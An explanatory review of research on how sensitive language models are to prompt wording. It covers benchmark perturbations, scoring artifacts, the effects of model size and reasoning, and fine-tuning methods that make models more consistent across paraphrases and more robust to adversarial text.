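*Brittlebench*, by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, applies 15 perturbations to existing benchmarks. Its October 2026 version focuses on six multiple-choice tests (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA) that cover general knowledge, science, misconceptions, mathematics and logic.

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos; dropping common words such as "of"; runs of extra spaces; spaces around punctuation; splitting words; merging words |
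| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt |
| Added text | A persona; an emotional phrase; an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrase | New vocabulary; new sentence structure; free rewriting |

Some of these changes are not small. By default, each word has a 50% chance of a typo, whereas Moradi and Samwald's tests began with one altered word per text. As Romanou and colleagues increased the number of typos, the accuracy of two large open models fell more or less steadily.

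Each change must leave the correct answer the same and keep all the information needed to find it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions altered with the four riskiest types of change (typos, dropped words, splits and merges) and rejected only five. In those five, the changes affected words essential to the question's logic, such as "greater than".

Three experts also labelled 35 questions for each combination of benchmark and risky change, and their labels agreed with GPT-5's 94% of the time. If GPT-5 almost never labelled a question as changed in meaning, the experts must have done so for about 6% of the questions. Some of the accuracy lost to word-level changes may therefore come from questions whose correct answer had changed.

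### Hard questions and awkward wordings

*Brittlebench* separates two reasons why a model's results vary. Some questions are hard however they are worded, and some the model gets right in one wording but not in another. If $\theta_i$ is the share of wordings of question $i$ that the model answers correctly, the variance of its results splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_i(\theta_i) + \text{mean}_i\left[\theta_i(1-\theta_i)\right]$$

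$Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first part measures differences in difficulty, and the second measures changes within a question. Take three questions in three wordings:

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | $\theta$ | $\theta(1-\theta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | 2/3 | 2/9 |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 |

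The variance of 1, 2/3 and 0 is 0.173, and the average of the last column is 0.074. They add up to 0.247, so wording accounts for 0.074/0.247, or 30%, of the total. Romanou and colleagues call this share the brittleness score.

The brittleness score captures changes that average accuracy doesn't show. Suppose the model got each of the three questions wrong in only one wording, and that wording was different for each question. Its accuracy would be 67% with every wording, so comparing accuracies would reveal no sensitivity, but its brittleness score would be 100%.

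Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and for more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Its share was over half on MMLU and GPQA, and lower on the other four tests. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now have similar knowledge of the material in MMLU and GPQA, so they differ mainly in robustness. Guessing is another possible cause, especially on GPQA, where the questions are very hard. A model that guesses anew for each wording would have a brittleness score near 100% with no understanding of any of them.

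Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once, so their score also includes any variation that would occur if they repeated the same prompt. They describe the wording component as an upper limit. Variation between identical runs can be large. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked Kimi K3 which of two things it would deal with first in an everyday emergency. Over four runs with identical wording, the model changed its choice on 35% of the prompts. Those were questions of preference, and the model sampled its words at random. Romanou and colleagues ran Claude at the setting that minimises randomness, so the problem should be smaller there.

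### How much accuracy the models lost

The table shows average accuracy on the unaltered questions across the six tests, and the loss in percentage points from the most harmful change in each group. "None" means every change in the group raised average accuracy.

| Model | Unaltered | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
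| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 81.5% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 78.5% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 75.7% | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 66.4% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 64.7% | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | none |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 43.5% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | none |

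These are worst cases. Across all six word-level changes, Claude lost an average of 3.2 points and GPT-5 lost 5.5. Typos hurt GPT-5 most, but Claude lost more from runs of extra spaces, which leave every word legible.

The losses also differ a lot between benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling their six benchmarks with replacement. The 95% interval for the word-level loss was 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5, so the results don't establish that GPT-5 is more fragile than Claude. For paraphrases, GPT-5's interval was 0.7 to 12.4 points.

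A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Padding with line breaks or quotation marks changed the ranking most. Pairs of perturbations usually did more harm than single ones, and the worst pair lowered the MMLU score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 by about 45%.

### Right answers marked wrong

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The templates varied the instruction, the labels on the options and the way of asking for an answer, but did not change the question.

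The researchers first graded three multiple-choice tests by likelihood scoring, which picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, regardless of what the model would write. If a template leads the model to begin with "The correct answer is", the probability that its response starts with an option's label may be a poor predictor of the answer it would go on to give. The researchers then let each model write its answer and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether it matched the correct one.

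On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, the accuracy of Gemma 2 (9 billion weights) ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the judge model scored the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.005, and it was almost the same with GPT-4o-mini as judge.

The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for Gemma 2 under the judge, which cannot be right if the standard deviation is. For $n$ values with a range of $R$, the standard deviation is smallest when one value lies at each end and all the others lie in the middle:

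$$s \geq \frac{R}{\sqrt{2n}} = \frac{0.17}{\sqrt{24}} \approx 0.035$$

That is seven times the reported figure. A range of 0.017 would fit, so the paper may have a misplaced decimal point.

Using the judge also made model rankings steadier. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but from 0.15 to only 0.50 on GPQA. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the judge made almost no difference (0.96 in both cases), because the rule-based scoring already recognised equivalent expressions.

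People then marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, in all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong. The share was 88% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 52% on GPQA. Hua and colleagues take this as confirmation that templates matter little. But for the other 27% of questions, changing the template changed whether the answer was correct at least once. Neither scoring software nor random sampling can explain this, because people did the marking and the models always chose the most probable next word. A question falls in this 27% if even one of its 12 answers differs, so most of these questions may be fairly stable. Still, average accuracy can stay steady while many individual answers change, as in the example of the three wordings.

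### Signs of the same problem in *Brittlebench*

In *Brittlebench*, a model has to put the letter of its answer inside a tag, and a program reads only the text inside that tag. When the prompt included solved examples and quotation marks as padding, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) had an accuracy of 10.7%, far below what guessing would achieve. Misunderstood questions can hardly explain a score that low, so the model probably often failed to produce a letter that the program could find.

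A separate analysis of Claude's reasoning left out answers that the program could not read. In that analysis, typos, dropped words and extra spaces lowered Claude's scores by 2.4 to 2.8 points on average, compared with 5.1 in the main results. The analysis also gave more weight to large benchmarks, which may explain some of the difference, but unreadable answers are a plausible explanation for the rest.

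The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raise a similar doubt. In Brittlebench, Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) solved 53.8% of the unaltered problems, and adding text such as a persona raised this to 65.6%. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the same model solved 95 of 100 GSM8K problems. The 41-point gap between the two tests is more likely to come from differences in prompts and scoring than from the model's mathematical ability.

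On the programming test HumanEval, word-level changes to the prompt lowered Llama 3.3's success rate from 47.6% to 1.8%. These were real failures, since the code would not run, but they happened because the model copied the changes into its code. Given a prompt with split words, a model would write "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", where the logic is correct but the extra spaces break the code.

### Templates and damaged questions

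The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hua and colleagues changed the template and kept the question intact, while Brittlebench's word-level changes damage the words of the question. Brittlebench also finds little sensitivity to paraphrases, the mildest of its changes, except in GPT-5. No open model lost more than 1.2 points, and Claude lost 0.4.

Rigid scoring is a good explanation for the large losses from padding, which leaves the question intact, but a weaker one for the losses from typos. Zhu and colleagues compared typos with filler such as "um" and "you know", using the same scoring for both. With 10% of words affected, the accuracy of Qwen3.5 (9 billion weights) on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 70.6% when they replaced letters with ones from neighbouring keys, and to 56.9% when they swapped adjacent letters. With filler, accuracy was 84.0%.

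Part of that loss is also measurement error, though of another kind. A swap can turn 15 into 51, which changes the correct answer, so a model that solves the altered problem correctly is marked wrong. Across four open models, 77% of previously solved problems were marked wrong when a swap affected a number, and 33% when it did not. Altered numbers cannot explain the 33%, which is still a substantial loss.

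Zhu and colleagues also used problems with an added irrelevant sentence, and put typos in either the relevant part or a stretch of irrelevant text of the same length. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the typos were in the relevant part and by 2.5 points when they were in the irrelevant text. So typos mainly lower accuracy when they affect information that is needed to solve the problem and that the model cannot recover from the rest of the prompt.

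### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models on rewritten questions that contained no typos. One version replaced words with synonyms, and the other changed only the grammar, for example from active to passive voice. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 points, and grammatical changes lowered it by 1.64. The researchers conclude that models depend more on particular words than on sentence structure.

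The paper's own example suggests another reason. A question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others. The synonym version changes the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities", and another option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". The original phrases are technical terms, and knowing them is part of what the question tests. The model that did the rewriting was instructed to preserve such terms but did not always do so, and the paper reports no human check of the results.

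A comparison with *Brittlebench* supports this. Llama 3.3 lost 9.3 points on MMLU when Kostić and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, but an average of only 0.8 points across six tests when *Brittlebench* used paraphrases that changed the vocabulary. The benchmarks differ, but human raters scored nearly all of *Brittlebench*'s paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5.

Strict scoring also inflated the losses on SQuAD, where the model must find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. When words were replaced with synonyms, Llama 3.3 lost 5.1 points if its answer had to match the expected one exactly, 3.5 if it got credit for overlapping words, and 1.9 if the score measured similarity of meaning. The last measure also gives some credit to wrong answers, so it may understate the loss.

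The rankings changed little on MMLU because the models' scores fell by similar amounts. The correlation before and after the synonym substitutions was 0.98. On SQuAD and on AMEGA, a set of clinical questions with free-form answers, the correlations were between 0.87 and 0.93.

### Does size help?

Kostić and colleagues found that larger models tended to lose more points on MMLU when synonyms replaced the original words. The correlation between the logarithm of a model's size and its drop in score was 0.84. On SQuAD and AMEGA the correlation was negative (−0.47 and −0.67), so larger models tended to lose less on those benchmarks.

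A model that scores close to chance, which is 25% on MMLU, has little accuracy to lose, and this largely explains the MMLU result. The last column below divides each model's loss by how far its original accuracy was above 25%.

| Model | Accuracy | Loss in points | Loss as a share of accuracy above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
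| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 77.2% | 8.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |

Measured this way, the larger models are about as robust as the smaller ones or somewhat more so. Brittlebench also shows a modest benefit from size when the changes are at the word level. The worst loss fell from 9.3 points in the smallest Qwen3 model to 7.5 in the largest, and from 9.4 in the smaller Llama 3.1 model to 7.1 in the larger. With padding, however, the middle-sized Qwen3 model lost the most.

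In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a larger Llama model handled typos better than a smaller one, especially typos that replaced letters with neighbouring keys. Those typos lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score by 18 points and the 70-billion-parameter model's by 1 point. Swapping letters lowered their scores by 28 and 13 points, respectively. The larger model is also from a later release, so the difference may not be due to size alone, and its figures come from only 100 problems.

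*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested only one model, Qwen-plus, so the "scaling law" it reports is not evidence about model size. Another model wrote ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, making 132,000 prompts including the originals. A third model, Grok-4-fast, scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with a higher average score had a smaller spread of scores between versions, and a straight line through the results accounted for 70% of the variation.

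A relation like this can arise without any deeper cause. If ten answers score 90 and one scores 35, the low score reduces the mean from 90 to 85 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 16. Scores also cannot exceed 100, so a very high average leaves little room for spread. The instructions to Grok-4-fast required different scores for even subtle differences between answers, which adds some spread. Some of the variants were deliberately vague, but the judge saw only the original instruction, so an answer could lose marks for following the vaguer wording.

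Model judges' preferences also depend on how the prompt is worded. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models compare pairs of answers under two judging prompts with the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same answer under both prompts for eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini for seven. Ten questions is a very small sample, and choosing the better of two answers is harder than checking an answer against a known solution, which is what Hua and colleagues' judge did.

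### Does reasoning help?

A model that reasons before it answers may be able to work out what a damaged question means. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 using questions with typos, dropped words and extra spaces. These changes lowered accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21% without step-by-step reasoning, and from 93.02% to 90.64% with it. Reasoning thus reduced the loss from 2.79 points to 2.38, a statistically significant but very small benefit.

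The perturbations also made the reasoning slightly worse, by about two points out of 100 in GPT-5's ratings. Answers with higher-rated reasoning were more often correct, but this link is weaker than it looks because GPT-5 could see the correct answer while rating, although its instructions were to judge only the reasoning.

Zhu and colleagues found the opposite effect in GPT-5.4, which they tested on four benchmarks with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high.

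| GPT-5.4 | Unaltered | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| High reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

Typos made by hitting a neighbouring key lowered scores by 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 points with it. The researchers suggest that a model carries an early misreading through a long chain of reasoning instead of correcting it.

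The evidence for that is weak. Each benchmark contributed only 100 questions, and the gap between 81.5% and 75.8% is about two standard errors if the answers are independent. Most of the extra loss came from the text-continuation test HellaSwag, where the loss rose from 6 points to 23. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, reasoning cut the loss from 16 points to 8.

Reasoning can also make a model look more fragile by raising its score on the unaltered problems, which leaves more room for a drop. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o solved 42 of 100 GSM8K problems, and 40 after letter swaps. With reasoning, it solved 90, and 70 after the swaps. The drop grew from 2 problems to 20, but the model still solved 30 more of the altered problems with reasoning than without it.

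### Newer models

In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested how paraphrases affect four models newer than Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which date from 2025: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash, Kimi K3 and Jev 1.13 (whose version number includes a September 2026 date). Their prompts describe a person or animal at little risk and an object about to be damaged, such as a dog in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour in the rain. The model picks which it would deal with first.

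Another model rewrote each of the 285 prompts once, and two more models checked that each rewrite kept the meaning and the order of the options. This left 262 pairs. The table shows how often each model put the person or animal first.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Change in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
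| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

None of the changes is statistically reliable, which is consistent with the small effect of careful paraphrases on most models in Brittlebench. The interval for Jev is too wide to rule out a large shift. The test measures preferences, which have no right answer. It also compares overall rates, so opposite changes on individual prompts would cancel out.

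## Fine-tuning against the weaknesses that prompts expose

Developers can train a model to respond the same way to different wordings of a text. Such training also tests some of the explanations for fragility. If paraphrases get different answers because their hidden states lie far apart, bringing those states together should make the answers more consistent. If fine-tuning destroys robust features from pre-training, preserving them should make classifiers harder to fool. And if classifiers inherit flaws from the pre-trained model, repairing that model should make the classifiers built on it more robust.

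### Training on prompts that state the wrong label

A common defence, adversarial training, adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training data. Generating these texts takes time because attacks such as TextFooler have to search for each one. Yang and colleagues avoid this search by using the prompts from their attack, PAT, without filling in the blanks. Each prompt hides some words of the original text and adds a trigger stating the wrong label. The researchers fine-tune the classifier to bring its embedding of each prompt (a vector that summarises the whole text) closer to its embedding of the original text.

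If $f(x)$ is the embedding of a text $x$ from the training set $X$, and $f(x_p)$ is the embedding of its prompt, the method adds the loss

$$L_p = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \|f(x_p) - f(x)\|^2$$

and minimises

$$L = \alpha L_o + (1-\alpha) L_p$$

$L_o$ is the ordinary classification loss, which is low when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability. Without it, the network could bring $L_p$ to zero by giving every text the same embedding. Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 for the short film reviews (MR) and sentence pairs (SNLI), and to 0.2 for the long reviews (IMDB), so most of the weight is on $L_p$.

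Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The review "I like this movie, and watched it on Sunday" has the embedding (1.0, 0.4), and its prompt, which begins with "It is a bad movie", has (0.2, 1.0). The squared distance between them is $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1.0$. If the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.9, $L_o$ is $-\log 0.9$, or 0.105. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the total loss is 0.1 × 0.105 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.91, and nearly all of it comes from the distance.

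The gradient of the distance term with respect to each vector is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 times the difference between the two vectors. With a step size of 0.1, each vector so moves 18% of the way towards the other. The prompt's embedding becomes (0.34, 0.89), the review's becomes (0.86, 0.51), and the squared distance falls to 0.41. In practice, training adjusts the weights that produce these vectors, and $L_o$ also affects the step.

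### How much the classifiers improved

The table shows BERT's accuracy on unaltered texts and its robust accuracy under two attacks, each on 200 texts.

| Texts | Training | Accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Ordinary | 89.6% | 46.5% | 51.0% |
| MR | Adversarial | 88.0% | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| MR | With prompts | 89.5% | 62.5% | 56.5% |
| IMDB | Ordinary | 93.7% | 16.5% | 65.0% |
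| IMDB | Adversarial | 91.0% | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| IMDB | With prompts | 92.2% | 67.0% | 80.5% |
| SNLI | Ordinary | 86.8% | 26.0% | 29.5% |
| SNLI | Adversarial | 82.5% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
| SNLI | With prompts | 84.8% | 50.5% | 44.5% |

Training with prompts raised robust accuracy in every test and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than two points. However, the comparison with adversarial training is uneven, because Yang and colleagues made prompts for all of the training data but, to save time, generated adversarial examples for only a quarter of it. The results show that their method achieves more with limited computing, but not that it would beat adversarial training that used all of the data.

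Yang and colleagues also tested the repaired classifiers only against the restricted TextFooler, with five candidate replacements per word, and don't report results against the full version.

The defence worked less well against PAT, whose prompts it uses, than against TextFooler. It cut TextFooler's success rate by 37% on MR, 68% on IMDB and 41% on SNLI, but PAT's by only 14%, 58% and 29%. On MR, the gain against PAT was 11 reviews out of 200. The defence did protect the classifier against TextFooler's synonym swaps, which it never saw in training, and that is a good result. But if the training specifically repaired the flaws that PAT's prompts expose, PAT's success rate should have fallen the most.

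It is also unclear which part of the prompt makes the classifier more robust. A reader would take "It is a bad movie" at the start of a review as evidence, but this training teaches the classifier to ignore it. Ignoring the trigger can't help against TextFooler, because TextFooler's texts don't contain one. Hiding words more likely explains the improvement against TextFooler, since it teaches the classifier not to depend on any single word. Training with blanks and no trigger would test this, but Yang and colleagues report no such experiment.

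### A penalty for conflicting answers

Elazar and colleagues tried to fix the pre-trained model itself by training the smaller BERT further on ParaRel's templates, with a loss that penalises different answers to two wordings of the same query.

Penalising different top answers directly would not work, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the top answer the same and so gives training no slope to follow. The researchers instead compared the probabilities that the model gives to all the permitted answers, such as a list of television networks. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution $Q$ is from another distribution $P$:

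$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

If $Q_n$ is the model's distribution for the $n$-th wording, the consistency loss sums the divergence in both directions over all pairs of wordings:

$$L_c = \sum_{n<m} \left[ D(Q_n \,\|\, Q_m) + D(Q_m \,\|\, Q_n) \right]$$

Suppose one wording gives "Showtime" a probability of 0.6 and "HBO" 0.4, and another gives the reverse. The loss for this pair is 0.16. With 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.6 and 0.4, the loss rises to 3.5. The top answers differ in both cases, but the loss is much higher when the model is confident in both answers.

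$L_c$ does not reward correct answers, so the researchers also kept training BERT to fill in blanks in the same sentences. They trained it on three relations (a work's original language, the network that first aired a programme, and what something is named after) and tested it on 25 others.

| Training | Accuracy | Consistency | Right with every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
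| Both losses | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Blanks only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |

The improvement carried over to relations not covered in training, so BERT did not just memorise which answers should match. But training BERT only to fill in blanks produced almost half of the gain in consistency (2.7 of 5.8 points), perhaps because the model got used to sentences of this type. Both losses were necessary because a model can satisfy the consistency loss by giving much the same answer to everything. When BERT was trained with that loss alone (last row), its accuracy fell below that of always choosing the most common answer for each relation (24.4%).

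### Does fine-tuning erase robust features?

In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) attribute the vulnerability to fine-tuning rather than pre-training. They argue that pre-training gives a model general, robust knowledge of language and that fine-tuning makes it forget some of this knowledge. In their view, adversarial training makes the forgetting worse, because altered texts differ from ordinary ones and pull the model further from its pre-trained state.

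The researchers' evidence for forgetting is the distance between the model's weights before and after training. This distance kept growing during adversarial training on film reviews, and it was larger when they put more emphasis on robustness. They acknowledge that the measure is imperfect, since weights can change a lot without changing what a network computes.

Their remedy, RIFT, keeps a frozen copy of the pre-trained model. During training, the classifier processes an attacked version of each text while the frozen copy processes the original. An added loss is lower when the classifier's vector for a text can be matched with the frozen copy's vector for the same text, from among other texts with the same label. The classifier must therefore retain information that distinguishes one positive review from another, even though labeling them doesn't require it. Matching against texts with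 both labels worked less well, which the researchers attribute to a conflict with training the classifier to separate the two labels.

The table shows robust accuracy under the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, followed by robust accuracy under PWWS, the attack that uses dictionary synonyms.

| Model and texts | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial training | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 38.1% / 40.7% | 74.8% / 68.3% | 77.2% / 70.1% |
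| RoBERTa, IMDB | 42.1% / 45.6% | 70.3% / 63.3% | 73.5% / 66.3% |
| BERT, SNLI | 40.1% / 19.4% | 75.7% / 72.9% | 77.5% / 74.3% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 43.4% / 20.4% | 82.6% / 79.9% | 83.5% / 81.1% |

RIFT did best in every test, so retaining information from pre-training does help. But it added only 1 to 3 points to the 18 to 60 that adversarial training had already gained. Dong and colleagues report that adversarial training also moves the model further from its pre-trained state than ordinary fine-tuning does, so distance from that state can't be what makes the ordinary classifiers fragile. Penalising the distance directly lowered BERT's robust accuracy on IMDB under one attack, from 74.8% to 73.9%.

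The researchers report that in ordinary fine-tuning, without attacks, retaining pre-trained information raised RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered reviews by about 0.3 points, and they describe forgetting as a smaller problem there. This limits how far forgetting can explain why TextFooler and PAT fooled classifiers that had only had ordinary fine-tuning. Models without any fine-tuning also give inconsistent answers on ParaRel, so pre-training did not make them entirely robust.

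In this experiment, making BERT more robust also made it much less accurate on unaltered text. After adversarial training, it got only 78.1% of unaltered IMDB reviews right, and RIFT raised this to just 78.3%. In Yang and colleagues' tests, ordinary BERT got nearly 94% right. The two studies used different samples, but a gap this large must come mostly from the training. Dong and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best accuracy under attack.

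### Many prompts for one task

Developers often fine-tune a large language model with the same instruction on every example of a task. In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) varied the instruction instead. For each task, they had ten language models write several hundred instructions. They used 400 of these for training, switching to another at random every few steps, and kept 50 for testing.

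The model is a Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, trained with LoRA, which freezes the pre-trained weights and trains small matrices added to them. The table shows average accuracy over five tests of reasoning and reading, and the standard deviation of accuracy across the 50 test prompts.

| Prompts used in fine-tuning | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 61.2% | 8.4 |
| One handwritten prompt | 81.9% | 4.8 |
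| The most accurate training prompt | 80.3% | 3.6 |
| One prompt chosen by a search method (ZOPO) | 83.3% | 3.6 |
| 400 prompts in turn (PAFT) | 87.5% | 1.3 |

The PAFT row uses the same settings for all five tests. The paper's main results use the best settings for each test, which hardly changes the average. About ten prompts gave most of the benefit.

In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the model without fine-tuning varied most across prompts, and training on a single handwritten prompt reduced the variation on all five tests. Some of the reduction may be due to higher accuracy, which leaves less room to vary. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning on a fixed prompt undermines robustness. The weakness that remains after fine-tuning on one prompt was already there, and training on more prompts can reduce it.

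The test prompts were new to the model, but they covered the same tasks as the training prompts and were written by the same ten authors. The fine-tuned model also answered in about a quarter of the time taken by models trained on one prompt. Wei and colleagues interpret this speed as a sign of better understanding. It could also mean that the model learned to give a short answer in the expected form whatever the prompt, which would reduce scoring errors.

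### Matching outputs and hidden states

Training on many prompts gives the model the same correct answer for each wording but doesn't compare its responses to different wordings. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) added this comparison in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*. They worked on requests to voice assistants, such as "wake me up at five am this week". The model has to extract the intent (setting an alarm) and the details (the time and date). They altered the requests with synonyms, paraphrases and, to imitate speech recognition errors, phrases that sound alike.

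Their method, PPCL, trains on the original and the altered request together and minimises

$$L = \lambda_1 L_C + \lambda_2 L_P + \lambda_3 L_{JS}$$

$L_C$ and $L_P$ are the ordinary losses on the original and altered request, and the $\lambda$s are weights. $L_{JS}$ measures how much the model's next-word probabilities differ between the two requests, averaged over the words of the response. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

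$$JS(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

This can't exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so one extreme disagreement can't dominate the training as it could in ParaRel's loss.

PPCL recovered on average 59% of the performance lost on intents and 69% of that lost on details. For example, if altered requests lower accuracy from 90% to 80%, recovering 59% of the loss brings it back to 85.9%. PPCL also did better than simply adding altered requests to the training data, while using a tenth as many of them.

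Responses to paraphrases can differ in length, so Qiang and colleagues averaged the probabilities over each response before comparing them. Averaging loses the order of the words, so "from Paris to Rome" and "from Rome to Paris" could have the same average. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly object that two summaries can be similar overall and still differ on a number or a conclusion. Their method splits each output into segments and penalises those whose meaning changes most. They report that it transferred better to other summarisation datasets than methods that compare whole outputs.

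Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, compared hidden states instead of outputs. Their method, CoIN, takes an instruction with an input and its answer, and pairs it with a paraphrased instruction for the same input and answer. Training draws the hidden states of these two together and pushes away those of other inputs with the original instruction. If $s^+$ is the cosine similarity to the paraphrase and $s^-_j$ the similarity to the $j$-th other input, the added loss is

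$$-\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s^-_j/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ is 0.05, which magnifies small differences in similarity. If an input has a similarity of 0.9 to its paraphrase and 0.8 to a single other input, the loss is 0.13. Swapping the two similarities raises the loss to 2.13.

Yan and colleagues used CoIN, which adds a loss to fine-tuning, to train Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on 25 datasets. They tested it on ten datasets, with tasks it had seen in training but instructions it had not. Its accuracy was on average 2.5 points higher than when the same model was trained on the same data without the added loss. Although they used only paraphrases in training, the model was also more robust to typos, substituted words and random strings of characters at the end of the instruction.

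### Conflicting gradients

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a 2026 master's thesis by Frederic Sadrieh, compared these approaches on tasks that the models were not trained on. Sadrieh trained four models (Llama with 1 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen3 with 0.6 and 8 billion) on 48 datasets, each with several handwritten templates. The 11 test datasets covered other kinds of task, such as deciding which noun a pronoun refers to.

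The thesis separates two ways in which wording can matter. A template may be bad for every example, or each template may fail on different examples, which average accuracy can hide, as in *Brittlebench*. If template A gets the first of two questions right and the second wrong, and template B does the reverse, both score 50%, although each question has a gap of 100 points between its best and worst template. Sadrieh calculates the share of the gap that average scores hide:

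$$1 - \frac{\text{gap between the best and worst template over the dataset}}{\text{average gap for a single example}}$$

This share is 100% for the two questions and averaged 54% over all datasets and models. It exceeded 70% on some tasks but was only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly every example. When the share is high, no single template can remove the problem, because the best wording for one example is a bad one for another.

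Sadrieh then compared the training gradients produced by different wordings of the same examples. A gradient specifies how every weight should change. In the smaller Llama model, the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite signs for 57% of the weights. Averaging the gradients, as ordinary training does, reduced their size by about a fifth because opposing values cancelled out.

The 57% is well below what chance would produce. With five wordings, about the average in this experiment, random signs would conflict on $1 - 2/2^5$, or 94%, of the weights. The gradients agreed fairly well overall, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54. Different examples in the same wording would also conflict to some extent, but the thesis doesn't measure how much.

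To reduce the conflict, Sadrieh adapted a method for merging separately trained models. Prompt-TIES sets the smallest 20% of each wording's gradient values to zero. For each weight, it then finds the direction, positive or negative, with the larger total and averages only the values in that direction. Suppose four wordings give a weight the values 0.6, 0.2, −0.5 and 0.01, and the last is small enough to become zero. The ordinary average is 0.08. The positive values have the larger total, so Prompt-TIES averages only 0.6 and 0.2, giving 0.4. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards random values instead of the smallest ones.

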